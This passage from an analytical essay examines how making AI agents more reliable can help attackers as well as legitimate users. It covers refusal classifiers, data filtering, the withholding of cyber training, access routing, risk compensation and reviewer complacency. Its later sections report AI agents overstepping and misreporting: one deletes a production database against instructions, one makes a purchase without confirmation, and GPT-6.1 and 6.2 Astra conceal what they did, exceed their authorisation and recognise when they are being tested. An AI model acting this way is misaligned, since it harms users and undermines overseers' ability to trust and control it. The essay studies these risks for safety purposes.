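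However, the trial can't show how much a more reliable model would have helped, because it compared people who had a model with people who had none. A model provides knowledge, speed and encouragement as well as errors. Participants also had to learn physical techniques, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If poor technique stopped most people, even a model that never made a mistake might have changed little.

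Tests of written work are more worrying. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with leading models as for those with only the internet. AISI checked some AI-written plans in a laboratory, so good scores didn't just reflect convincing writing. But carrying out a plan takes many more steps, and each can fail even when the written instructions are right.

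Isolating the effect of reliability would require a different kind of trial. Researchers could give two groups the same model and have experts correct its mistakes for only one of them. The difference in results would show how much the mistakes hindered the other group. To study consistency alone, researchers could compare two models that give correct advice equally often, where one always fails on the same questions and the other fails unpredictably. Participants who could ask again and test the answers might do better with the unpredictable model, while those with enough materials for only one attempt might prefer to know in advance which questions the model gets wrong.

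## Can a model be made dependable for some tasks and not others?

Since reliability often makes attacks more likely to succeed, a developer would ideally make the same agent dependable at handling refunds but unreliable at breaking into networks. Developers can try to do this by choosing which tasks to train it on, adding refusals and filters, or withholding knowledge. These methods differ in how much their effects on one kind of task spread to others.

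### Planning, checking and recovering from mistakes

The effects of training spread to the widest range of tasks when developers train general working habits. They usually do this with reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can grade. For example, the model might attempt a programming task many times while a test program checks each result, and training then makes the successful sequences of actions more likely. Attempts succeed more often when the model plans ahead, tests its own code and fixes its mistakes, so these habits become more common.

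Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes the model, released in July 2026, as much better at verifying its work and trying again until it succeeds. When an engineer at a trading firm asked it to build a market data feed, it had no live feed to compare with, so it wrote a test program to check that its code read the exchange's data correctly. Lovable, a company whose customers build apps with AI, reported that the model's results varied far less from run to run, which would be a gain in what Rabanser and colleagues call consistency. But Anthropic chose which testimonials to publish, and this one includes no figure for the drop in variation.

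An intruder needs the same habits, so this training will help with attacks even if no training task involved one. In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call progress on the reliability and security of AI agents "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". They mean this as encouragement, but it also explains why such progress is hard to confine to harmless uses.

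General training doesn't improve every kind of reliability, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the model was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but made up facts slightly more often. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Better planning and checking evidently didn't lead it to admit uncertainty when it should have.

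### Knowing when not to answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary tests teach models to bluff. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p can then expect this score from answering:

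p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering has an expected score above zero only if the model's chance of being right is greater than the threshold. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, so a model that is 80% sure does better by abstaining.

In a comparison OpenAI published alongside the paper, its older o4-mini model got 24% of a set of short factual questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The newer model made about a third as many errors without getting more answers right. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, this is close to an ideal safety gain, because it adds almost nothing to general capability.

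Like more accurate confidence estimates, this would help the intruder as well as the shop. Suppose an agent finds ten sets of login details, of which four work, and each false one has a 10% chance of alerting the defenders when tried. An intruder who tries all ten has a 53% chance of going unnoticed (0.9⁶). If the agent learns to discard five of the six false ones, the chance rises to 90%. The GTG-1002 attackers had to check Claude's invented findings, so such an improvement would have helped them.

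Even if a developer applied the penalty only to questions about the shop's returns policy, a model that learned to check its confidence before answering might well do so on other subjects. The developer would have to test for this. Abstention therefore spreads less than planning only in that it adds no new skills, though it makes existing skills more usable for everybody.

### Refusals and classifiers

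Refusal training directly targets constraint reliability. Developers reward the model for declining harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on similar subjects, so that it learns to tell them apart.

How dependably a model refuses harmful requests can change independently of its other skills. Anthropic tested its models on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without the extra protections it adds in its products. Opus 4.8 responded harmlessly to 97.46% of them and the far more capable Opus 5 to 96.34%. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's nines, that is a small fall from 1.6 to 1.4. Anthropic attributes the fall mainly to answers about illegal drugs and disordered eating that contained too much practical detail. The share of harmless requests that the models refused also fell, from 0.35% to 0.09%.

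Companies also use separate systems, called classifiers, to watch for misuse. For Opus 5, a probe first examines the model's internal activity during every exchange. If the probe flags something, a second language model reviews the conversation, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks it. Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks its own automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

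Long attacks give a classifier more chances to intervene. If it had a 50% chance of catching each of ten steps, and the steps were independent, an attacker would get through all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. But the steps probably aren't independent, because a disguise that works once may keep working.

Three outside companies tested the safeguards on Opus 5. One spent about 100 hours and completed one of the test tasks, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. The other two completed none. That suggests the protection is fairly strong, but safeguards of this kind can fail, and because they leave the model's abilities intact, anyone who gets past them has a model as reliable as the one other users have.

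### Removing the knowledge

A developer can instead try to make the model ignorant of a dangerous subject. The most thorough way is to filter the text the model learns from. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material relevant to biological threats filtered out. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned).

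The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. People can add the missing knowledge by retraining a model, but the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with safeguards added after training. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it, for example through a search tool. Filtering had removed facts but left the ability to reason from them. An agent that was better at planning and searching could therefore undo some of the benefit by looking up more of what it lacked. The filtered models were also much smaller than the leading ones, and a larger model might work out some missing facts from related science.

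In unlearning, developers train a finished model further so that it does badly on one subject but keeps its performance on others. This is much cheaper than training a new model, but the knowledge may only be suppressed, and later training can bring it back.

Bengio and colleagues call data filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from a model after its release. They say researchers still need to develop reliable unlearning, as well as tests to confirm that nobody can easily restore the unlearned knowledge. They recommend work on both filtering and unlearning for biological and chemical weapons, and they include data filters among their priorities for preventing child sexual abuse material.

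For cyber misuse, however, their priorities are harder tests of attacking ability, monitoring of AI agents, and tools that help defenders find and fix flaws faster. The list includes neither filtering nor unlearning, probably because attackers and programmers need much the same knowledge. To write secure software, a programmer has to understand how a program can mishandle memory or let in someone with the wrong password. Instructions for making a dangerous virus have far fewer everyday uses, so a developer can remove them with less loss of useful ability.

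The two-job agent is therefore a hard case for this method. Removing its knowledge of networks would hinder the intruder, but it would also make the agent worse at working out why the shop's own systems had stopped responding.

### Opus 4.7: an attempt to hold back cyber skills

Developers can also choose what a model practises after it has learned from text. They can leave out exercises in a dangerous field, or try to reduce the model's skills in that field while others improve. Anthropic tried the second approach when training Claude Opus 4.7, released in spring 2026. It said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, but did not describe its methods.

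The coding scores below come from The Decoder and the cyber scores from the blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a summary of Anthropic's system card:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (SWE-bench Pro) | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% |
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Reproducing known flaws (CyberGym) | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Partial attack on Firefox | 22.8% | 45.2% | – |
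| Complete attack on Firefox | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

Coding improved by almost 11 points while scores on two of the three cyber tests stayed level, which is roughly what a successful attempt would look like. The Decoder reports that accuracy on a test of reasoning about documents also rose, from 57.1% to 80.6%. According to thezvi, the model refused 0.28% of harmless requests, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6.

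The cyber results are less reassuring than they first appear. Opus 4.6 had already scored 96% on the hacking challenges, so Opus 4.7 had little room to improve. CyberGym left more room, since Mythos Preview scored 83% on it, and is the best evidence that something held Opus 4.7 back. On the Firefox test, though, Opus 4.7 got partway to a working attack about twice as often as Opus 4.6. If this test used 250 attempts, as a later version did, the two models' totals for complete attacks differed by only one, three against two.

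No published score shows how Opus 4.7 would have done without the attempt to hold it back, so Anthropic might have suppressed a gain that would otherwise have come with better coding, or there might have been no gain to suppress. thezvi considered the new classifiers more important than the change in training and saw them as a rehearsal for protecting Mythos-class models.

### Opus 5: leaving the training out

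Opus 5 provides a better test. Anthropic says it intentionally avoided training either Opus 5 or Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, so any difference in their cyber skills should come mainly from general improvement. Both models still learned related skills from programming practice, and their general training text presumably covered the subject.

Anthropic ran several cyber tests with the safeguards switched off:

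- OSS-Fuzz uses about 830 entry points into open-source programs. The model has to find a flaw without any hints about where it is, then turn it into as powerful an attack as it can.
- The Firefox test starts from 50 kinds of crash that an earlier model had found, with five attempts at each. A full success means running the attacker's own code to copy a secret. The test leaves out some of the browser's normal defences.
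- ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. It tracks how far the model gets towards full control.
- CyScenarioBench, by the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out an attack in several stages and recover from errors. Anthropic used nine of its scenarios.

Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for cyber work at the time, provides a point of comparison. The last column is the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed:

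| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete attacks | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox: any progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Firefox: complete attacks | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench: complete attacks | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench: scenarios solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

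Every score rose, some by a large margin. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete attacks in 410 attempts and Opus 5 produced 99. On the Firefox test, the share of attempts that produced a complete attack rose from less than a tenth to more than half. Anthropic says that Opus 5 improved substantially at cyber tasks because it became more generally capable. This is strong evidence that a model can become more reliable in a dangerous field even when its developer leaves out training in that field.

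It may still have slowed the improvement. Opus 5 caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. On the Firefox test, the share of partly successful attempts that became complete attacks was 13% for Opus 4.8, 60% for Opus 5 and 98% for Mythos 5. Specialised practice, or something else that Mythos 5 has, seems to make the most difference in the last steps of an attack.

Opus 5 shows no such gap in harmless programming work. Anthropic reports that on CursorBench, a programming test, it came within 0.5% of the best score of Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards for general release. Anthropic also reports that it beat every other model on Frontier-Bench, another programming test. In complete attacks, however, Opus 5 closed only 31% to 75% of the gap. One would expect this pattern if leaving out cyber training had selectively held the model back.

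The comparison has two weaknesses. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are different models, and some other difference, such as size, could matter more for writing attacks than for ordinary programming. On Frontier-Bench, Opus 4.8 also took over whenever a safety classifier refused a request to Opus 5 or Fable 5, which may have lowered Fable 5's score more because its classifiers were stricter. A cleaner experiment would be to train two copies of one model, one with cyber exercises and one without, and compare the copies on both attacks and ordinary work.

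Better planning and error recovery may not explain the whole rise, either. CyScenarioBench comes closest to testing those skills, yet Opus 5 improved on it by only nine points, though with just nine scenarios, that result could depend on which ones were included. Much of Opus 5's improvement at writing attacks may instead come from a better understanding of code. A lack of persistence wasn't holding it back much, since its average on ExploitBench rose only from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 signs of progress when a second version of the test prompted it to continue after it stopped early.

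### Weak networks need fewer new attacks

In AISI's results, which Anthropic printed in full, Opus 5 looks closer to Mythos 5. An early version of Opus 5 completed The Last Ones, a simulated company network with 32 steps, in 8 of 10 attempts, which AISI considered comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On a similar network with some basic defences, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. It didn't complete a simulated industrial control system that only Mythos Preview had completed.

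AISI concluded that the three models were similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks once inside. But thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 can't improvise chains of exploits as Mythos 5 can, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training.

Both can be right, because AISI builds its networks around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An agent can get far into such a network without inventing a difficult new attack on a browser. Leaving out cyber training may therefore do more to protect well-maintained software than to protect a company that has neglected its updates. The intruder in the original example would probably target the company.

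The sequence of Opus models suggests that any delay is short. On the Firefox test, the rate of complete attacks rose from 1.2% for Opus 4.7 to 8.8% for Opus 4.8 and 52.4% for Opus 5, all within a few months. Small changes to the test might explain some of this increase, but are unlikely to explain most of it.

### The methods compared

| Method | What improves | What happens to dangerous tasks | Side effects on legitimate work |
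|---|---|---|---|
| Training in planning, checking and recovery | Almost any long task | They improve as well | Large gains |
| Calibrated abstention | Fewer confident errors | Attackers get fewer false leads, which helps most when they must avoid alarms | The model withholds some answers that would have been right |
| Refusal training and classifiers | Obedience to the developer's limits | The system blocks many of them, but the ability remains | Some legitimate requests fail |
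| Filtering training data | Ignorance of one subject | They get harder if they depend on rare facts, unless someone supplies the facts | None observed in the biology experiment, probably larger for cyber |
| Unlearning | Ignorance of one subject | They get harder until someone restores the knowledge | Related harmless knowledge may suffer |
| Leaving out training in one field | Nothing directly | They still improve, perhaps more slowly at the hardest steps | Little visible loss in Opus 5 |

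Filtering data and leaving out some training both change the model itself, so they keep some of their effect even if an attacker gets past every refusal. They suit different dangers, however. Filtering works best when an attacker is held back by not knowing a few facts. Leaving out training can do little when the obstacle is programming skill, as Opus 5 shows.

### One model with different access

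The remaining option is to accept that the model is dependable at both jobs and control who can use it for each. Anthropic does this by keeping Mythos 5 out of its consumer app and offering Fable 5 there with classifiers attached. When a classifier flags a request, the system passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead of refusing, and tells the user (The Hacker News, 2026).

Using a classifier to route requests between models comes closer than any of the training methods to an agent that is reliable at some tasks and unreliable at others. One of the strongest models answers ordinary programming questions. A request to attack a browser, but only if the classifier recognises it, goes to a model that completed such an attack in 8.8% of attempts, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5. Legitimate users whose requests the classifier flags by mistake still get some help.

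Fable 5's cyber classifier also catches people who mean no harm, because it covers far more than writing attacks. The Hacker News reports that it also covers reconnaissance, discovering flaws, and moving from one machine to another inside a network, all of which defenders have to study and rehearse too.

Anthropic estimates that Fable 5 reroutes requests in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to CSO, a publication for security managers. But Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that in early testing the system rerouted his routine work on incident response, attack detection and basic forensics. One person's early tests don't establish an error rate, but both accounts can be accurate. Most people never ask about security, so the average over all sessions can be low even if the system often reroutes requests from those who do.

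Even an accurate classifier will produce many false alarms if attackers are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 security-related requests comes from an attacker, and the classifier catches 95% of the attackers' requests while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 requests, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999. Making it stricter would catch at most five more of the attackers' requests and could inconvenience hundreds more legitimate users.

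Anthropic restricted Opus 5 more narrowly. The model may look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually sell software. Anthropic reasons that people defending a program normally have its source code, while attackers often don't. It still blocks writing exploits and penetration testing, which means attacking a network to find its weaknesses. Anthropic expects Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, although in its tests they catch almost as large a share of clearly harmful requests.

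Part of this improvement comes from changing the rule rather than from classifiers getting better at recognising attackers. Attackers can read open-source code as easily as defenders can, and OSS-Fuzz shows that Opus 5 is very good at finding flaws in it. The new rule relies on it being harder to turn a flaw into a working attack. Opus 5 is weaker at that step and its classifiers still block it, so the training decision and the access rule both limit how much it can help an attacker there.

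People with a legitimate need can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for fewer restrictions. The program covers bug bounty work, vulnerability research and, for companies, penetration testing. This replaces some blocked requests with paperwork. A large security firm can easily prove what it does, but an unpaid volunteer who maintains widely used software might find it harder.

Safeguards can also make an agent less reliable at harmless work. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, was the first Opus model to launch with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, Fable 5's successor. Anthropic notes that the model scored lower on AutomationBench, a test of ordinary business tasks, because the safeguards' interventions counted as failures. If a shop's agent stops halfway through a refund, the shop has the same problem whether the model or a classifier made the mistake.

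Access controls work only while the developer runs the model, because the developer can't reroute requests or verify users once people run it on their own machines. For open-weight models, the only lasting protection is whatever the developer managed to leave out of the weights before release. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, depending on the skill.

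## Do more reliable systems get used in riskier ways?

Making an agent more dependable also changes how people use it. If the shop's refund agent makes fewer mistakes, the shop may let it handle more refunds, or larger ones, and so lose some of the safety gain. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation.

A simple model of accidents is

expected harm = N × f × h

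where N is the number of uses, f is the share of them that fail, and h is the average harm per failure. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 refunds a day, gets 2% wrong, and costs the shop $50 with each mistake. The expected loss is $1,000 a day. A better agent gets only 1% wrong, so the shop gives it 3,000 refunds a day. The expected loss is now $1,500, half as much again, although each refund is safer than before.

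If the failure rate falls by a factor of k, the gain disappears once N × h grows by the same factor. The shop would break even at 2,000 refunds a day, or at 1,000 if the average mistake cost $100. If each 1% fall in the failure rate raises N × h by about e%, expected harm is proportional to f^(1 − e). More reliability reduces harm when e is below 1 and increases it when e is above 1. For the shop, e is about 1.6.

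The shop may still be right to expand. If each correct refund saves $5 of staff time, the shop's daily gain after losses rises from $3,900 to $13,350. Expanding becomes a problem when other people bear the losses, because the shop then has less reason to count them.

The formula covers only accidents. More reliable attacks do more harm even if the number of attempts stays the same.

### When developers compete

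Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled risk compensation among AI developers in a 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive version of the model, starts with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and tell every company, but several years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

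In the model, each level of safety allows a certain maximum performance. A company that accepts a greater risk of disaster gets a more capable system if it avoids the disaster. After a safety breakthrough, the company can build the same system with less risk, or build a more capable system and take on more risk again. Modeling Cooperation notes that risk compensation usually removes only part of the benefit of seat belts and bicycle helmets, but companies competing to build the best AI could lose all of the benefit of a safety breakthrough.

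They can't do this if they are already at the model's "performance boundary", where further performance is prohibitively expensive. Suppose, for example, that the risk of disaster is proportional to a system's performance score, and nobody can afford to build a system that scores above 150. A cautious company accepts a risk of up to 10%, and takes on the full 10% because its rivals would otherwise overtake it. A reckless company accepts up to 30%.

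| Risk per point of performance | Cautious company | Reckless company |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | Score 100, risk 10% | Score 150, risk 15% |
| 0.08% | Score 125, risk 10% | Score 150, risk 12% |
| 0.05% | Score 150, risk 7.5% | Score 150, risk 7.5% |

A small breakthrough, from 0.10% to 0.08%, makes the cautious company's system more capable but no safer. The reckless company can't build anything more capable, so its risk falls. Only the larger breakthrough makes both companies' systems safer. Modeling Cooperation draws the same surprising conclusion from the full model, that safety improvements may be most useful when companies care little about safety. If companies already care somewhat, small improvements may encourage them to be more reckless.

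Total risk can rise in the model, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The model therefore supports the claim that competition can waste a safety gain more than the claim that safety research does harm.

For reliability, however, the most important assumption is that a safety improvement doesn't move the performance boundary. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that it might, and expects some risk compensation if it does, though probably less than among companies far from the boundary. If unreliability comes from a few missing skills, as Cotra suggested, one fix could both make systems safer and raise the boundary. In the example, halving the risk per point while raising the highest achievable score from 150 to 200 would bring the cautious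 company back to a 10% risk.

Subsidizing the more careful companies may not solve the problem. Trager and Emery-Xu also co-wrote *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models companies that divide their spending between safety and performance. Safety spending determines the chance of disaster, and performance spending determines competitiveness (their co-author quevivasbien, in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*). The paper finds that subsidizing companies only slightly more safety-conscious than their competitors doesn't reliably promote safety. A subsidized company can spend the money it saves on performance.

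Greater capability could also lead a company to spend more on safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that capability research can increase the safety budget of a reasonable developer in a rush if further usefulness brings diminishing returns. A company whose model already does most of what customers want can more easily give up some usefulness for safety. This seems more likely for a company with a comfortable lead than for one whose customers would switch to a slightly better rival.

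### Earned trust and complacency

Often the first thing a company changes when an agent improves is how much people check its work. If a reviewer catches a share c of the agent's mistakes, the formula becomes

expected harm = N × f × (1 − c) × h

Suppose the refund agent gets 10% of cases wrong and a reviewer catches 90% of those, so one refund in 100 goes wrong. The developer then cuts the agent's error rate to 1%, and the shop stops reviewing its work. One refund in 100 still goes wrong. The tenfold improvement in reliability has saved the shop the cost of a reviewer without making its customers any safer.

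Checking a more reliable agent less often can be sensible. If a check costs $1 and has a 90% chance of catching a $50 mistake, it is worth making only when the agent is wrong more than about 2.2% of the time. For a $5,000 mistake, that threshold falls to about 0.02%. If the agent's error rate is between the two, a shop can reasonably stop checking small refunds and keep checking large ones.

Complacency is different because a reviewer who hasn't found a mistake for weeks may go on approving refunds without reading them properly. If the share of mistakes caught falls from 90% to 20% as the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, then 0.8 refunds in 100 go wrong, barely fewer than the 1 in 100 before. The shop is also still paying for a safeguard that it wrongly believes is working.

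A log that shows people automatically approving more of an agent's actions is consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, a company could plant a few known errors, some minor and some serious, and see which ones its reviewers catch as the agent improves. It should also check how much evidence supports the reviewers' trust. After 100 refunds without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, and the record is even weaker evidence about a task the agent hasn't tried.

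Review is easier if an agent always fails on the same tasks, as agent A does in the first section, or if its confidence estimates identify the doubtful cases. If errors become rarer on average but follow no pattern, reviewers are more likely to become complacent, because they have to check more correct work to find each mistake.

People also give agents more freedom for reasons other than reliability. In *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a March 2026 Princeton University submission to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues warn that the reliability gap grows as agents become more capable and people entrust them with more consequential actions. They give examples of agents that had too much freedom. An assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a production database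 despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

These cases are evidence against a simple risk-compensation explanation. If companies hand over work because agents look capable, or because competitors are doing it, N and h will grow whether or not reliability improves. A lower failure rate then means less harm than there would otherwise have been. Risk compensation weakens the case for reliability only to the extent that people take more risk because systems have become more reliable.

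Criminals also decide how much of an AI system's work to check. If Claude had been more reliable, the GTG-1002 attackers could have reviewed less of its work and run more attacks at once.

### The model OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its poor constraint reliability. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of a Wall Street Journal report, the model was better than the company's earlier models at finishing demanding tasks without human help, but did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of whether it did what people wanted.

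OpenAI found two main faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission or relied on outside tools when doing so was unsafe (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

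Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from being "lazy" when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. Suppose the refund agent can't open an order record. A lazy agent would give up, while a persistent one would look for the order number in the customer's emails. An agent that is persistent but careless about what it is authorised to do might log in with a manager's password. Persistence can therefore improve task reliability and damage constraint reliability, unless the developer also trains the model to recognise which methods it may use.

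The decision shows that constraint reliability can determine whether a model is released. If GPT-6.1 Astra had kept to its authorised scope and reported its work honestly, OpenAI would presumably have released a model that could do more without supervision. In the formula, safety research that solved these problems would have lowered the failure rate, but it would also have raised the number of public uses from zero to whatever customers wanted.

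OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI intended the model to be its most capable for complex professional projects. By then, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it with their internet access cut off.

The new model doesn't seem to be a clear advance in constraint reliability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that it performed as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports (thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). That omission resembles one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, although the published comparison doesn't show which of the two models was worse.

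GPT-6 Astra is also a disputed standard. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own tests. But according to Mint, AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. An agent that keeps to its limits in one set of tests can break them in another, so a company's choice of tests partly determines which agents pass.

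If GPT-6.2 Astra oversteps about as often as GPT-6 Astra, and customers give it longer and more important jobs, expected harm will rise. thezvi similarly argues that unchanged scores mean losing ground, because the challenges grow and the tests become more misleading. The system card reports more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. If a model behaves better under test than in use, an approval process that relies on tests will approve it too early.

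OpenAI also strengthened its monitoring and containment and tightened access to the less restricted versions. Those measures could reduce the harm from each failure even if the model fails just as often. To tell whether they outweigh the risk from the extra use, OpenAI would have to collect figures after release, such as how often the model oversteps per thousand hours of customers' work and how much damage follows.

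### Thresholds that rise with autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues want organisations to set minimum standards before letting an agent act alone. An organisation could require certain consistency and safety scores before moving an agent from an isolated trial into real use, and higher scores for more autonomous work. They point out that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because people check the output before using it. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when acting alone.

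Under the formula with a reviewer, an agent working alone needs a failure rate ten times lower to be as safe as one whose reviewer catches 90% of mistakes. For autonomous work in critical infrastructure, researchers at Princeton University suggest the range of 99.9% to 99.999% from the first section, and in March 2026 they thought no agent came close. They also recommend retesting after model updates, since newer models aren't always more reliable, and giving operators ways to undo an agent's actions. An undo function leaves f unchanged but reduces h, as long as someone notices the mistake in time.

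High reliability thresholds take a lot of testing to verify. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a tester needs about 3,000 independent tasks without a failure. For 99.999%, the number is about 300,000. The tasks also have to resemble the work the agent will do, and testers may not have seen the rare situations in which failure would be worst.

A fixed limit on the failure rate doesn't limit total harm, either. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but twice as many flights at that rate would still mean twice as many disasters. To keep expected harm below some limit H, a company needs

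f ≤ H / (N × h)

A shop that tolerates losses of $1,000 a day can accept a 2% error rate on 1,000 refunds, but only about 0.67% on 3,000. The requirement must get stricter as use grows, even if the agent's autonomy stays the same.

Thresholds may also encourage the behaviour in Trager and colleagues' model. Once an agent passes, a company under competitive pressure has a reason to use it up to the limit of permitted risk. A threshold can stop the company from exceeding that limit, but may not give it a reason to stay well below. Rabanser and colleagues' warning about premature deployment also applies here, because people may treat passing a reliability test as sufficient when it is only necessary.

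Passing a reliability test gives little evidence about whether an agent can be misused, so a standard for autonomous work would also have to test whether the agent obeys only people with the authority to instruct it.

### Spending more on the few dangerous tasks

Another reply is to use ordinary agents for most work and reserve slow, expensive and highly dependable ones for tasks where failure could be catastrophic. The usual objection to costly safety measures is that a company that adopts them will lose to one that doesn't. But if a share s of the work costs m times as much, the total bill rises only by a factor of

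1 + s(m − 1)

Making 0.1% of the work 100 times as expensive adds about 10% to the total cost. Making 1% of the work that expensive nearly doubles the total, so the proposal depends on keeping the share of dangerous work very small.

The extra money could pay for several models to check each action, or for a model that developers have vetted more thoroughly and can monitor more easily. Companies already organise some human work this way. Most employees can't move money from the company's bank account and have to ask one of the few who can. A shop could likewise let its ordinary agent handle small refunds but require it to ask a more dependable agent before changing the refund policy or paying out a large sum.

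The weak point is deciding which tasks are dangerous. Suppose the company correctly identifies tasks that carry 90% of the catastrophic risk, and the expensive agent makes failure on them 100 times less likely. About 11% of the original risk remains, nearly all of it from tasks the company missed. Even a perfect agent would only reduce this to 10%. Finding the missing tasks would help more, but some disasters build up from many ordinary actions, none of which would justify using the expensive agent on its own.

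The company might also give the expensive agent decisions that people used to make. The safety gain would then depend on how it compares with those people rather than with the cheaper agent. If it fails a tenth as often as they did but makes twenty times as many decisions, expected harm doubles.

An intruder won't send an attack to the more careful agent for approval, so the arrangement protects against misuse only if the ordinary agent lacks the permissions to do the work itself. This restriction is much like a warhead's permissive action link. AI companies could enforce it most easily in their own research, where they control the computers and can decide which agents may alter a training run or the tests a new model must pass.

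## Can dangerous development be slowed while reliability work goes on?

Reserving dangerous tasks for a few careful agents changes how people use AI but not how fast it develops. Differential technological development is meant to influence the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up safety features and slowing down more dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002.

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into advice for funders and governments in 2022. They recommend speeding up safety technologies, which make a risky technology less harmful, defensive technologies, which protect people from it, and substitutes, which offer similar benefits with less risk. For the agent that can handle both refunds and intrusions, more dependable refusals would be a safety technology, and software that repairs flaws in company networks would be a defensive one. A substitute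 might be a refund program that can look up orders and pay customers but can't run commands on a network. General task reliability doesn't fit this scheme well, because it prevents accidents at the shop but also makes intrusions more likely to succeed.

Suppose intruders will have a dependable attack agent in 12 months, but companies need 18 months to repair their networks, so they will be exposed for six months. Research that brings both dates forward by three months leaves them exposed for just as long. To shorten the exposure, someone has to narrow the gap between the two dates, either by speeding up the repairs or by delaying the attack agent.

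### Funding and publication

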